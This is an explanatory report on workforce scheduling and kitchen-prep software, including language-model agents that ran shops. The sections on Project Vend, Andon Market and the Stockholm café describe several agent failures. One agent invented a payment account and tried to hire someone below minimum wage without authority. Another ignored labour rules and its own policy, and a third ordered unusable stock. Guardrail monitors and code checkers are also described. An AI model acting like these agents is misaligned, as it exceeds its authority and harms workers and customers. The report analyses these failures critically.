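- Managers set standard start and end times for shifts.
- They tried to give each employee the same days and times every week.
- They offered a core group of part-timers 20 or more hours a week, though without a firm guarantee.
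- Staff could swap shifts through a phone app without going through a manager.
- In 13 of the 19 shops, Gap paid for one or two extra people during four-hour windows when the researchers' analysis showed a shortage.

The researchers' first report, in 2018, estimated that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. A later analysis, summarised by Equitable Growth, found 3.3% more sales and 1.8% less labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. It included all 19 treatment shops, whether or not their managers had followed the plan. Another estimate, adjusted for how closely managers followed the plan, put the gain at 16.4%. The 5.1% figure is safer because it compares the shops as they were randomly assigned and doesn't depend on a measure of each manager's effort.

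Labour fell partly because people arrived on time more often. When one person is late, a colleague may have to stay longer or skip a break, and the shop pays for the extra time. Managers said that staff with regular start times could remember when to leave home and which bus to catch.

The schedules changed little. Across the sample, the standard deviation of an employee's weekly hours was 71% of that person's average. For someone with average time in the job, the changes reduced this ratio by only 4%. In the treatment shops, 75% of survey respondents said they had some input into which days they worked, compared with 66% in the control shops. The average employee did not get more hours, and overall staff turnover did not fall, although experienced staff became less likely to leave.

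Sales rose a lot for such a small change in schedules, and the extra staff are an obvious alternative explanation. They cost about $31,200, while the 2018 report estimated $2.9 million in additional revenue. The extra staff would account for between $125,000 and $874,000 of that, based on Fisher, Netessine and Krishnan's earlier range of $4 to $28 in sales for each dollar of payroll. They probably can't explain the whole increase, but they could explain a good part of it if the true rise in sales was closer to 3.3% than 7%.

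Treatment shops also held launch meetings and sent staff to monthly discussion groups, and that attention may have raised morale by itself. There were only nine control shops, so an unusual year in one or two could noticeably change the result. The experiment is good evidence that a clothing shop can make schedules somewhat steadier without losing sales, but weaker evidence that steadier hours alone produced the full gain.

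### Servers, cashiers and late arrivals

Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021), in *Call to Duty*, examined only how much notice restaurant servers had of their shifts. They studied 1,444,044 transactions at 25 restaurants of an American chain, which posted schedules a week ahead. Some servers then took on an extra shift at short notice, usually two days, and others agreed on the day to stay longer.

Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, an essay by one of the three researchers, explains how they made the comparison fair. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so servers who stayed late could not pick their tables. The researchers adjusted for each server's usual sales, party size, time of day and how many tables the server had already handled. Managers may ask people to stay when business is unusually good, so the researchers also used instrumental variables,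 a statistical technique meant to isolate schedule changes unrelated to how much customers were going to spend.

Bills were about 4.4% smaller when the server had agreed that same day to work longer, because servers suggested fewer extra or more expensive dishes. With about two days' notice, there was no significant difference on average, though strong sellers brought in 4.3% more and weak sellers 1.9% less.

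The length of the added work may matter as well as the notice servers get. The extra shifts averaged six hours and the same-day extensions only two and a half, so servers who wanted money had more reason to welcome the extra shifts. The study cannot fully separate the effects of length and notice. It also found no immediate loss of productivity around cancelled hours, but a server who loses a shift may react by looking for another job, which would not show in that week's bills.

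Same-day changes can still be worthwhile despite a 4.4% loss. A server who would sell $500 of food on a regular shift would sell about $478 on an extension, which is far better than leaving the tables without a server. The researchers conclude that restaurants should plan more of the extra work a few days ahead. Using a model, they estimate that this could raise expected profit by up to 1%, though no restaurant tried it.

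Lu and colleagues studied the consistency of schedules rather than advance notice, using records of more than 1.2 million shopping baskets handled by 126 cashiers at a local grocer. Cashiers scanned items 0.95% faster when they worked at consistent hours of the day, and 1.63% faster when they worked on consistent days of the week. For people hired during the study, the gains were 3.39% and 7.93%. These results suggest that steady schedules speed up new staff more than long-serving staff, although managers often reserve the steadiest schedules for the latter. The study did not assign schedules at random, so some unmeasured difference between steady and unsteady weeks may account for part of the gains.

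Irregular schedules can also leave shifts understaffed. A study by Kwon and Ananth Raman, in Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), found that inconsistent schedules can increase both lateness and absence. Kwon and Raman accept that such schedules may help managers match staff to demand. But an optimiser that counts every scheduled worker as present will overstate that benefit, because the schedule itself affects who turns up.

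### What 280 million shifts show

Borja Apaolaza, Santiago Gallino and Caleb Kwon assembled a much larger set of records, covering 280 million shifts at 20 American retailers, for *What Makes Scheduling "Responsible"?*, a working paper that Gallino (2025) lists among his submitted articles. *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn* (Gallino and Apaolaza, 2026) explains the results to managers. The researchers used LASSO regression, which drops measures that add little to a prediction, to find which of 166 scheduling measures best predicted who would leave.

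Retailers that gave two to three weeks' notice of schedules lost about 5% of their staff each month, compared with 7 to 8% at those that gave less than a week. If those rates held all year, a retailer would lose 46% of its staff at 5% a month and 63% at 8%. But one retailer with 12 days' notice lost under 4% a month, while another with similar notice lost nearly twice that share. At two of the 20 companies, scheduling had almost no connection with turnover.

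The best predictors also varied with the kind of work. In busy grocery and convenience shops, short rests and fatigue mattered most. In fashion and cosmetics, where staff often depend on commission and regular clients, fairness and consistency mattered more. Short rests, long runs of working days and unstable start times affected part-timers and newer employees most. A clopening may therefore do far more harm at one chain than at another.

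These patterns are predictions and do not show that changing a schedule would change who leaves. A retailer that gives three weeks' notice may also pay better or train its managers more carefully. The study is valuable because its range makes it hard to believe that the Gap result, or any single rule about notice, applies equally to every shop.

### The case for flexible hours

Employers argue that flexible schedules put staff where the customers are. This is worth taking seriously, since Mani and colleagues linked understaffed peak hours to lost sales. Kwon and Raman also suggest, in a study of Fair Workweek laws, that flexibility may be an important source of productivity in shops.

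At Gap, however, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Williams and colleagues cite the same percentage for another retailer. Some of the remaining variation was useful, because shops also need people to unload deliveries and change displays. Weekly totals can also hide useful adjustments within a day. But much of the instability came from headquarters, which changed deliveries, promotions and executive visits at short notice; one shop expected 250 boxes and received 11.

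Some workers do want flexibility. About half of Gap's part-timers wanted more hours, while others wanted only the short hours they had, and 49% held a second job. Staff using the shift-swapping app took 72% of the shifts that colleagues or managers posted at least a week ahead, half of those posted one to three days ahead, and only 30% of those posted less than 24 hours ahead.

In weeks when employees used the app, they worked about an hour less on average than originally scheduled, which they may not have expected. The app helps a student with an exam give away a shift, but it does not guarantee another shift to replace the lost pay.

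The restaurant results are too limited to support the Brookings essay's conclusion that lawmakers could cut required notice from two weeks to a few days. The study measured servers' sales, which could hold steady even if a parent had to pay a babysitter to work on two days' notice. Voluntary extra shifts would keep most of the flexibility that workers value, provided that those who decline them don't lose hours later.

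### How much of the harm comes from the software

None of these studies compares schedules written by software with schedules written by hand under the same budget, so the software's share of the harm is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the Gap experiment, in which the scheduling program kept running as before and managers who made schedules steadier usually did so by overriding part or all of its drafts. The program's drafts were therefore part of the problem, but shops could improve their schedules without removing the program.

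When Gap banned on-call shifts, it changed its scheduling program so that managers could not enter them, and the practice stopped immediately. Before that, headquarters and store managers could use the same program to pass the risk of a slow day to the staff.

Other causes lay outside the program. Shops that exceeded their hours appeared in red in an email to the whole district, which gave managers a strong reason to cut shifts late in the week. Better software could not have prevented the late deliveries and promotions unless headquarters had settled its plans earlier. Pradeep Pendem, one of the Gap researchers, puts more of the blame on the systems, which he says "have failed to consider worker well-being" (quoted in Christie, 2022, *Study finds worker-friendly scheduling boosts bottom line*). That is a fair criticism of how vendors and chains set up the programs, but an optimiser can take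 well-being into account once someone writes a rule for it or puts a price on it.

The right price is hard to find. Suppose replacing a shift leader costs the burger restaurant $2,000, and each clopening raises the chance that Ana quits by one percentage point. Each clopening then has an expected cost of $20, more than the $16 the restaurant saves by giving her the Saturday opening. With that cost in its settings, the same optimiser would give the shift to Ben, even if the restaurant cared only about profit.

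Few restaurants know how much turnover costs them or how much clopenings affect quitting. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that turnover may have cost one department-store chain as much as 20% of its payroll, but payroll budgets often leave out the time needed to train new staff. The effect of clopenings is even harder to establish, because a company can't tell from past records whether the people who left would have stayed on a different schedule. Gallino and Apaolaza recommend that companies test changes at a few sites first and measure the results. They know of no company that has fully adopted their approach of tailoring schedules to each site's data.

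## How software decides how much food to prepare

To turn the demand forecast into an amount of food, the software splits expected sales by menu item, converts dishes into ingredients using the recipes, and subtracts what the kitchen already has. The restaurant throws food away if the result is too high and runs out of dishes customers want if it is too low.

### From the freezer to the fryer

On Thursday, the program at the invented burger restaurant forecasts sales of 40 chicken sandwiches on Friday evening, each with one fillet. It adds four in case the evening is busier than expected, which makes 44. Ten fillets are already thawing in the fridge, so Thursday's list shows 34 to take out of the freezer. For an ingredient used in several dishes, such as lettuce, the program adds up the amounts for all those dishes.

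On Friday morning, the kitchen gets a prep list of jobs to finish before the rush: bread 44 fillets, mix the sauce, wash the lettuce. The program or a manager assigns each job to someone on the crew.

Cooking prompts come later, during service, and are based on forecast sales only minutes ahead. Suppose chicken sandwiches sell at 15 an hour around six o'clock. Frying takes eight minutes, and the restaurant keeps a cooked fillet in the warming cabinet for at most 20 minutes. A batch started now therefore has to cover the next 28 minutes, when forecast sales are seven sandwiches. Two cooked fillets are already in the cabinet, so the screen over the fryer shows five.

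A wrong prompt from the software at six o'clock does little harm if the next one corrects it. A mistake in the prep list is harder to correct, because by Friday evening it is too late to thaw more chicken in the fridge.

The program can calculate how many fillets are in the cabinet by subtracting the number of sandwiches sold from the number of fillets the cooks report finishing. But this count will include a fillet that someone dropped on the floor. A camera over the cabinet avoids this error by detecting the fillets that are there. Cameras can also track demand. The National Restaurant Association's *AI on the menu* (2023) describes a system that compares the food on the assembly counter with the number of customers in the queue.

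### How many portions to prepare

The four extra fillets come from a standard rule for choosing a quantity before demand is known. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before finding out how many people want one. The rule is to prepare food up to the point where

chance of covering demand = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Cu is the profit lost on each missing portion, and Co is the cost of each wasted one. If a sandwich sells for $6 and its ingredients cost $2, Cu is $4 and Co is $2. The restaurant should then prepare enough to cover demand on Cu/(Cu + Co) = 4/6, or two-thirds, of similar evenings.

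With 40 portions ready, one more has about an even chance of selling. It earns $4 if it sells and loses $2 if it doesn't, so on average it adds 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = $1. Each further portion is less likely to sell, and once that chance falls to one in three, the average gain from adding a portion is zero.

Suppose demand on Friday evenings follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. To meet all demand on two Fridays in three, the kitchen must prepare 0.43 standard deviations more than the mean, which is 40 + 4.3, or about 44. The table compares this quantity with others, counting profit as sales minus the cost of ingredients.

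| Portions prepared | Chance of covering demand | Average number of customers who miss out | Average portions wasted | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34% | 6.3 | 2.3 | $130 |
| 40 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | $136 |
| 44 | 66% | 2.3 | 6.3 | $138 |
| 50 | 84% | 0.8 | 10.8 | $135 |

If the forecast mean is 32 when true demand averages 40, the same rule sets the quantity at about 36. The restaurant then runs out on two evenings in three instead of one in three and loses about $8 an evening. As with the queue at the counter, the till does not record the customers who could not get what they wanted.

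The result depends just as much on the two costs, which someone has to estimate. If customers who can't get chicken buy a burger that earns $3 instead, a missing sandwich costs the restaurant only $1, and the best quantity falls to 36. If some of those customers never come back and the loss is $10, the best quantity rises to 50. Leftover sauce that keeps until Saturday costs very little, so it makes sense to prepare plenty.

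### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each item separately, although the same people prepare all of them. If the full list takes 200 minutes and the morning crew has 180, the crew must hurry or leave something unfinished. A program can instead cut the portions that add the least profit per minute of work. Reducing the chicken from 44 portions to 42 lowers average profit by only about 60 cents, so the kitchen can often save time with little loss of profit. But the program will do this only if someone has entered how many minutes each task takes and how many people are available.

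Neither Cu nor Co includes the risk that a rushed cook will be burned by hot oil. A prompt to drop another five fillets may arrive when the cook is already emptying one fryer and filling another. The chain could limit how many prompts one person gets at a time, or add a penalty for time pressure to the calculation, as it can for short rests in a schedule.

Food safety has to be a hard limit. If the fridge can keep only 40 breaded fillets cold enough, the restaurant should not prepare 44, however profitable the last four might be.

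A cook may also know that the nearby school has moved its football match to this Friday, which raises expected demand for chicken sandwiches from 40 to 50. The rule would then give 54 portions. If the cook hears about the match on Thursday morning, the restaurant can thaw more chicken, but by Friday afternoon she may only be able to warn the counter staff that the chicken will run out.

### How PreciTaste's products work

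PreciTaste sells kitchen software to restaurant chains. According to vendor text in the Restaurant Leadership Conference's *Restaurant AI Solutions*, the company's Prep Assistant works out how much to prepare each day, its Planner Assistant schedules production, and its Station Assistant uses cameras to guide the crew at each food station.

Intel's *Mac Haik Restaurant Group Enhances Dining with AI* describes PreciTaste's Prep Assistant at a franchisee of First Watch, a breakfast chain. Intel makes the processors that PreciTaste's models run on, so this is a seller's account. The program calculates how much food to prepare from a year of past sales, recent daily sales, recipes, stock, the weather and the season. It spreads preparation evenly over the week, which partly addresses the workload problem, and recalculates the amounts if food runs out early. Cooks tap a task on the screen when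 they start it and again when they finish.

The camera system combines the forecast with a reading of how full each food pan is. PreciTaste's *How QSR Customer Saw a 5.6x ROI Within a Year* (2023) describes a Mexican food chain where a pan that was 70% full needed a fresh batch immediately during the lunch rush, while 30% was enough at two in the afternoon.

PreciTaste reports that five workers in these restaurants did the tasks of seven, and calls this a 29% increase in labour efficiency. But 29% is the reduction in workers, and output per worker would have risen by 40%. The company compared restaurants that used its system with others that didn't, but doesn't say how it chose them or whether the five workers had to work harder. Microsoft repeats the claim in a product sheet as a general advantage of the system.

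Claims about waste reduction vary widely. Restaurant Business' *Restaurants take a closer look at computer vision* reports the company's claim that its tools can cut waste by up to 50%, while Intel's *Station Assistant* puts the reduction from the camera product at up to 10%. Intel states in a footnote that it does not control or audit other companies' data. Even a correct waste figure is of little use without a figure for missed sales. In the chicken example, cutting the quantity from 44 to 36 reduces waste by 63% but leaves the restaurant worse off.

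Accuracy claims have a similar weakness. Intel reports that forecasts at the First Watch restaurants were 95% accurate, but it doesn't define accuracy. Suppose a restaurant sells 25 items, and sales of each item vary independently with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Total sales then have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The typical error is 5% for total sales but 25% for any one item, and the kitchen has to decide how much of each item to prepare.

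All these results come from PreciTaste, its customers or its technology partners, not from independent measurements. Outsiders would find them difficult to check because the chains using the cameras have signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Restaurant Business. A fair test would install the software in randomly chosen restaurants and record waste, stockouts and injuries in all of them.

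The chains may still have good reason to try the camera system. It costs about $2,000 to install and $399 a month per site, or roughly $13 a day in fees. If the system corrected a forecast error like the one for chicken on two items every day, the savings would more than cover the fees.

### How Starbucks miscounted its milk

Even a perfect forecast gives the wrong quantity if the stock count is wrong. If the burger restaurant plans to have 44 thawed fillets for the evening and has 10, but its records show 20, it thaws 24 more instead of 34 and ends up 10 short of its plan.

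In September 2025, Starbucks announced that it was rolling out an app called Automated Counting to its North American cafés. Staff held a tablet up to the shelves, and the app counted milk, syrups and other drink ingredients using a camera and LIDAR, which measures distance with a laser. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that the aim was to cut an hour of counting to 10 or 12 minutes. The app's maker, NomadGo, advertised 99% accuracy.

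Staff could see many of the app's errors because they were standing in front of the shelf. In *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, Cunningham reports that ten café workers and managers told Reuters the app often miscounted, confused similar kinds of milk or missed items. Even a video Starbucks published showed the app missing a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting the bottles next to it.

Other errors appeared when the deliveries arrived. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, that if the app overcounted a product that was running low, the café didn't get enough of it. He said the tool "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time".

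GeekWire, summarising an investigation by Fast Company magazine, gives several causes. Reflections in shiny fridges doubled the milk count, and weak Wi-Fi could erase a count halfway through. New packaging required up to six weeks of retraining, and NomadGo's developers sometimes learned of it only once it was on the shelves. The app might therefore fail to recognise a holiday cup reliably for weeks after cafés began using it. The 99% figure came from controlled tests, so even if it is correct, it is a poor guide to the app's accuracy in a café in December.

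Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April 2026 that it was dropping its AI inventory tool, and told its baristas about six weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*). Staff went back to counting by hand. Starbucks first told Cunningham that it wanted to standardise counting across its cafés, but in July it told GeekWire that the tool "fell short".

Workers' accounts don't show how often the app was wrong. Starbucks had earlier said the app improved product availability, but not by how much. The shortages also had causes that accurate counting could not fix. Two former employees told Cunningham that in early 2024 less than a third of truck deliveries to the company's distribution centres were complete and on time.

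An earlier Starbucks program predicted each café's sales and recommended orders, which employees said tended to be too small. The company scaled it back in 2025 and gave cafés more control over their stock. Soon afterwards, at the start of an autumn promotion, many cafés received too much seasonal food, and a barista in Connecticut threw away three rubbish bags of it in one night. The promotion may have caused some of the excess, so the episode doesn't show whether people order better or worse than the program did.

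### Food that waits too long

A kitchen can also prepare the right amount of food at the wrong time. In May 2026, Chaac Pizza Northeast, a franchisee with 111 Pizza Hut restaurants, sued the chain over Dragontail, a system that manages kitchen orders and sends out deliveries. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Chaac blames the system, which Pizza Hut required it to use, for more than $100 million in losses.

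Chaac claims that the time cooked pizzas spent waiting rose from under five minutes to as much as 20, according to Restaurant Business. The alleged cause is that delivery drivers delayed accepting orders so that they could collect several at once (Fortune, 2026). These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they concern delivery more than cooking. If they are correct, pizzas would have gone out cold even when the kitchen finished them on schedule.

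### Who can change the amount, and who is responsible for safety

A cook can always ignore a prompt, but whether the chain allows it depends on its rules and on what the software records. At honeygrow, a chain of 53 restaurants that uses the Prep Assistant, managers assign the tasks and can see how each worker performs, according to Intel. A cook who breads 50 fillets because of the football match may look careless in such a record unless she can enter a reason. If the program's figure of 44 was right, her six extra portions reduce average profit by only about $3, so a chain loses little by letting cooks make small changes.

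Food safety rules hold people and businesses responsible. In the United States, many state and local rules follow the Food Code, a model published by the Food and Drug Administration. The code requires the business that holds a restaurant's permit to have a person in charge present during all hours of operation. That person must ensure that staff cook food properly and keep it at safe temperatures. In the European Union, Regulation 852/2004 gives the main responsibility to the food business operator, meaning whoever controls the business.

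The chain chose the burger restaurant's 20-minute limit for cooked fillets to protect their taste. For safety, the Food Code requires chicken to reach 74°C when it cooks. Hot food must then stay at 57°C or above, unless the restaurant follows a written procedure for throwing it away after a set time, usually four hours.

A camera that measures only how full a tray is can't detect how long the food has been there or whether the warming cabinet is working. If a cook puts fresh chicken fillets on top of old ones, the tray looks full, but the old ones may have been there too long. If the cabinet breaks down, the person in charge has to stop staff from using it, even if the screen still shows five more fillets to cook.

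## Language-model agents that plan shifts or run a shop

A cook who knows that a football match has moved needs someone who can change the forecast. If the restaurant had a language-model agent, the manager could type the news in a sentence. The agent could act on it only through the tools the company had connected. One agent may only be able to read the forecast and draft shifts, while another can message staff, order chicken or advertise a job.

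### How an agent differs from an optimiser

A language-model agent works on text, whereas a schedule optimiser can use a fact only once someone has entered it in one of its fields. The software around the language model sends it the instructions, recent messages and a list of available tools. The model then writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to look up everyone's availability on Friday. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and asks the model for the next step, repeating this until the job is finished.

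The manager of the burger restaurant could therefore tell the agent that Ben has exams until Thursday and that Ana should open on Saturday only if nobody else can. An optimiser would need Ben's dates in its availability table and a penalty for Ana's Saturday shift, which a store manager may be unable to set. But an optimiser that runs to completion finds the cheapest schedule that meets its conditions, while an agent that writes shifts directly may produce one that costs more than necessary or breaks a condition.

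A vendor can combine a language-model agent with an optimiser by having the agent turn the manager's request into constraints for the optimiser. The agent can still misread the request. If it wrongly records that an employee's exams end on Tuesday, the optimiser will find the cheapest schedule based on that date.

### Rules in the instructions and rules in code

A chain can put a rule in the agent's instructions, such as "leave at least 11 hours between shifts". The agent will usually follow it but may sometimes break it. Suppose thirty employees each work five shifts a week, and the agent gives one shift in a hundred to somebody who has had too little rest. If these errors are independent, the chance of a week without one is 0.99^150, or about 22%.

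A separate checker, written in ordinary code, can measure the time between each worker's consecutive shifts and reject any schedule with a gap below 11 hours. It fails only if the code has a bug or someone has entered the wrong limit or shift times.

An agent can also miss rules that are written as text. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that runs for months produces far more text than that, so it keeps notes and searches them. If it doesn't retrieve the note that contains a rule, the rule has no effect.

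A checker can enforce only what someone has stated exactly. It can check for 11 hours of rest, but it can't enforce fairness about weekends until someone defines it. A company can also limit an agent by withholding tools. For example, an agent without a tool for publishing schedules can't publish a bad one, even if its instructions have gaps.

### Scheduling agents on sale

Workforce.com's Scheduling Agent combines these methods. A manager chooses the site and week, and the agent proposes a plan based on the staff's availability, leave and past shifts, along with demand and the labour budget. The manager can approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes, and the agent creates shifts only after approval. In the Canadian version, the agent's schedule goes through the same checks as one written by a manager, which cover each province's rules on rest between shifts, overtime and minors. The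 agent can't publish the schedule, so the manager has to do that.

This description of the design comes from the vendor and does not show how good the schedules are. Managers can also type requests, such as keeping one worker off Mondays, and a company can set standing instructions for all its sites. A check against employment law would not catch a breach of such a request, so the manager would have to notice it in the plan.

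If the first plan is over the labour budget, the agent changes it before the manager sees it. The summary shows whether the final plan meets the budget, but the approval step protects the staff only if the manager reads the plan. To know whether Friday is short-staffed, the manager would also need to see which shifts the agent removed.

Toast, a Boston company that sells restaurant technology, introduced a similar package in October 2026. Fast Casual's *Toast expands AI tools for labor management, marketing* (2026) describes Toast IQ Team as combining sales forecasting, AI-assisted scheduling, performance figures, payroll and tip management. Some of its agents are still in beta testing with customers. "AI-assisted" could mean that a language model writes the shifts, or that an optimiser writes them and a language model answers questions about them.

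Toast claims that restaurants using its scheduling software had 41% fewer overtime hours per employee than those not using it. Restaurants that choose such software may already plan more carefully or employ more part-timers. The comparison also covers the scheduling software as a whole, so it isn't evidence about the agents.

### Project Vend

Experiments in which an agent ran a whole business reveal more about its mistakes. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. It managed no staff. Andon Labs' employees restocked the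 shop and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

The agent told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Its instructions said that the storage space held about 30 of each product and that the agent should not order far more, but nothing enforced this limit.

Customers noticed several of the errors, and the agent did not always stick to a correction. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of the customers. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

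In a second phase, Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and gave the agent better tools. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts these required checks among its most effective changes, so written rules can help considerably, although it changed too many things at once to isolate their effect. The agent still had no way to pay, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

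Anthropic also added a second agent as the first one's chief executive. It denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

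The agent made its worst staffing error when an employee reported shoplifting and it tried to recruit that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee objected that the agent had no authority to hire anyone, and it dropped the offer. A program that compared every wage offer with the legal minimum would have blocked this one even if no colleague had read the chat.

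### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna managed the staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and opening hours, interviewed applicants, and wrote the staff's schedules. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By July, it was running on a later model, Claude Fable 5.

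Most reports say the agent hired two workers, but Pirate Wires, which spoke to one of them, counts three. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. When the agent cancels a shift, people at the lab handle the wages, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

SFist reports that the agent scheduled nobody for the opening day, then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute. bzh.life reports that it also planned too few people for the weekend peak and changed the schedule after a discussion with the team. An optimiser that required at least one person for every opening hour would have rejected a schedule with nobody on the opening day.

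Mistakes about employment law are harder for customers to see. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), drawing on the German magazine Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour rules unless the workers watched for them. Employees can't watch for violations of the rule about breaks if they don't know the rule.

News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes the lab's separate guardrail program, which compares the agent's behaviour with its main instructions and alerts people to breaches. This comparison can miss a rule outside those instructions. Soon after the opening, the agent wrote its own attendance policy. According to the commentator Goryachev, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a written warning, and further ones could result in dismissal.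 The agent then stopped applying the policy, although one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Andon Labs eventually asked the agent to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. The agent recommended dismissal. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The agent gave advice and the worker's legal employer made the decision, though many headlines described this as the first time an AI had fired a person.

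The lab may have heavily influenced even the agent's advice. LobsterBlog, a critical newsletter relaying a report in TIME magazine, claims that the agent first recommended a formal warning and changed its answer after a manager made clear what outcome was wanted. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called the dismissal "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

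Sources disagree about the months before the dismissal. Stan writes that the agent issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training, while etailment reports 27 late arrivals and no warnings. The agent continued to excuse lateness after the change of model. News Anyway reports that in July, a worker who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and the agent recorded "no issue".

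Workers may welcome a lenient manager, and the agent was also generous with days off. But colleagues have to cover for someone who is late, and it is hard to plan around a rule that the agent ignores for months and then applies when the lab prompts it. Some of the staff disliked the arrangement, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who called it "nauseating and disgusting".

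Leniency may also depend on the model. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson, a founder of the lab, told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in the lab's tests. A chain that picked its agent by profit alone could end up with one that manages staff more harshly.

### What one shop can show

At Andon Market, an agent with these tools left the shop unstaffed and lost track of its own policy. The trial can't establish how often that would happen elsewhere. The lab changed the model during the trial and had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, which is plausible but untested. Scheduling two or three people is also far easier than scheduling the burger restaurant's thirty.

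The accounts are a poor guide to whether the shop could cover its costs. By mid-September, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left and the shop had taken in about $20,000 from sales, according to etailment. If that revenue went into the same account, the shop had spent roughly $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the language model cost about $20,000, which would leave about $2,500 for stock, decoration and wages, so the lab probably paid some of the costs from other money. Sales averaged about $130 a day. The agent estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life.

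Andon Labs also stands to gain from the attention. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, an investor in the company, describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" (*Andon Labs*). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. The founders told Observer that they want to find out what agents can't yet handle, and publishing the lost policy and the late openings fits that aim. Still, most of what outsiders know about the agent's decisions comes from logs that the lab selected.

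### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona applied for permits, advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. The baristas make the coffee and serve customers. It is unclear who their legal employer is.

The agent made poor ordering decisions. Willison (2026) quotes the lab's account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

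The kitchen programs that work from recipes would be very unlikely to have made the egg mistake, because they order eggs only if something on the menu contains them. An agent can find a new supplier or suggest a new dish, which those programs can't, but the same freedom lets it order food the kitchen can't use. A checker could compare each order with the menu and the storage space, and ask a barista about anything that didn't fit.

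The agent also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, as Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss* reports. The lab could instruct the agent not to do this, or change the messaging tool to hold each message until the barista's next shift begins.

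## When store managers change what the software proposes

The baristas in Stockholm could object to the agent's orders in a message. Store managers can't do this with an ordinary scheduling program, so when they disagree with it, they change the figure or the shift on the screen. Such a change to a forecast, a schedule or a quantity of food is called an override. Companies allow overrides so that managers can catch the software's mistakes, but managers make mistakes too. Field experiments have found that overrides can raise or lower profit.

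### Three ways to add a worker

Suppose the burger restaurant's software forecasts 80 customers for one hour on Friday evening because nobody has entered the school's football match, which was moved to that evening. The manager expects 100. She can edit the forecast, raise the number of staff for that hour, or give somebody an extra shift.

Workday, which sells workforce management software, provides multipliers for the first of these. According to its documentation, a user can multiply a forecast to allow for a season or an event, then click a button that turns the forecast into a staffing plan. A multiplier of 1.25 raises the restaurant's forecast to 100 customers and the work from 152 to 184 minutes, so the counter gets four workers instead of three.

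All three methods add a fourth person, but editing the forecast also affects every other calculation that uses it. If the kitchen program uses the same forecast, the restaurant will prepare more chicken for the match crowd. Adding a shift doesn't change the kitchen's plan. A headcount the manager typed in may be lost later, because Workday's button can overwrite the existing staffing plan.

Managers can use a setting they control to make up for one they don't. In the earlier example, a labour standard that was too low gave the counter three workers instead of four for 90 customers. If headquarters won't change the standard, the manager can forecast 98 customers, which is just enough for the software to round up to four workers. The counter then has the staff it needs, but a kitchen program using the same forecast would prepare about four chicken fillets too many. Anyone who later compares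 her forecast with the till records will also conclude that she overestimates demand.

### What the software records

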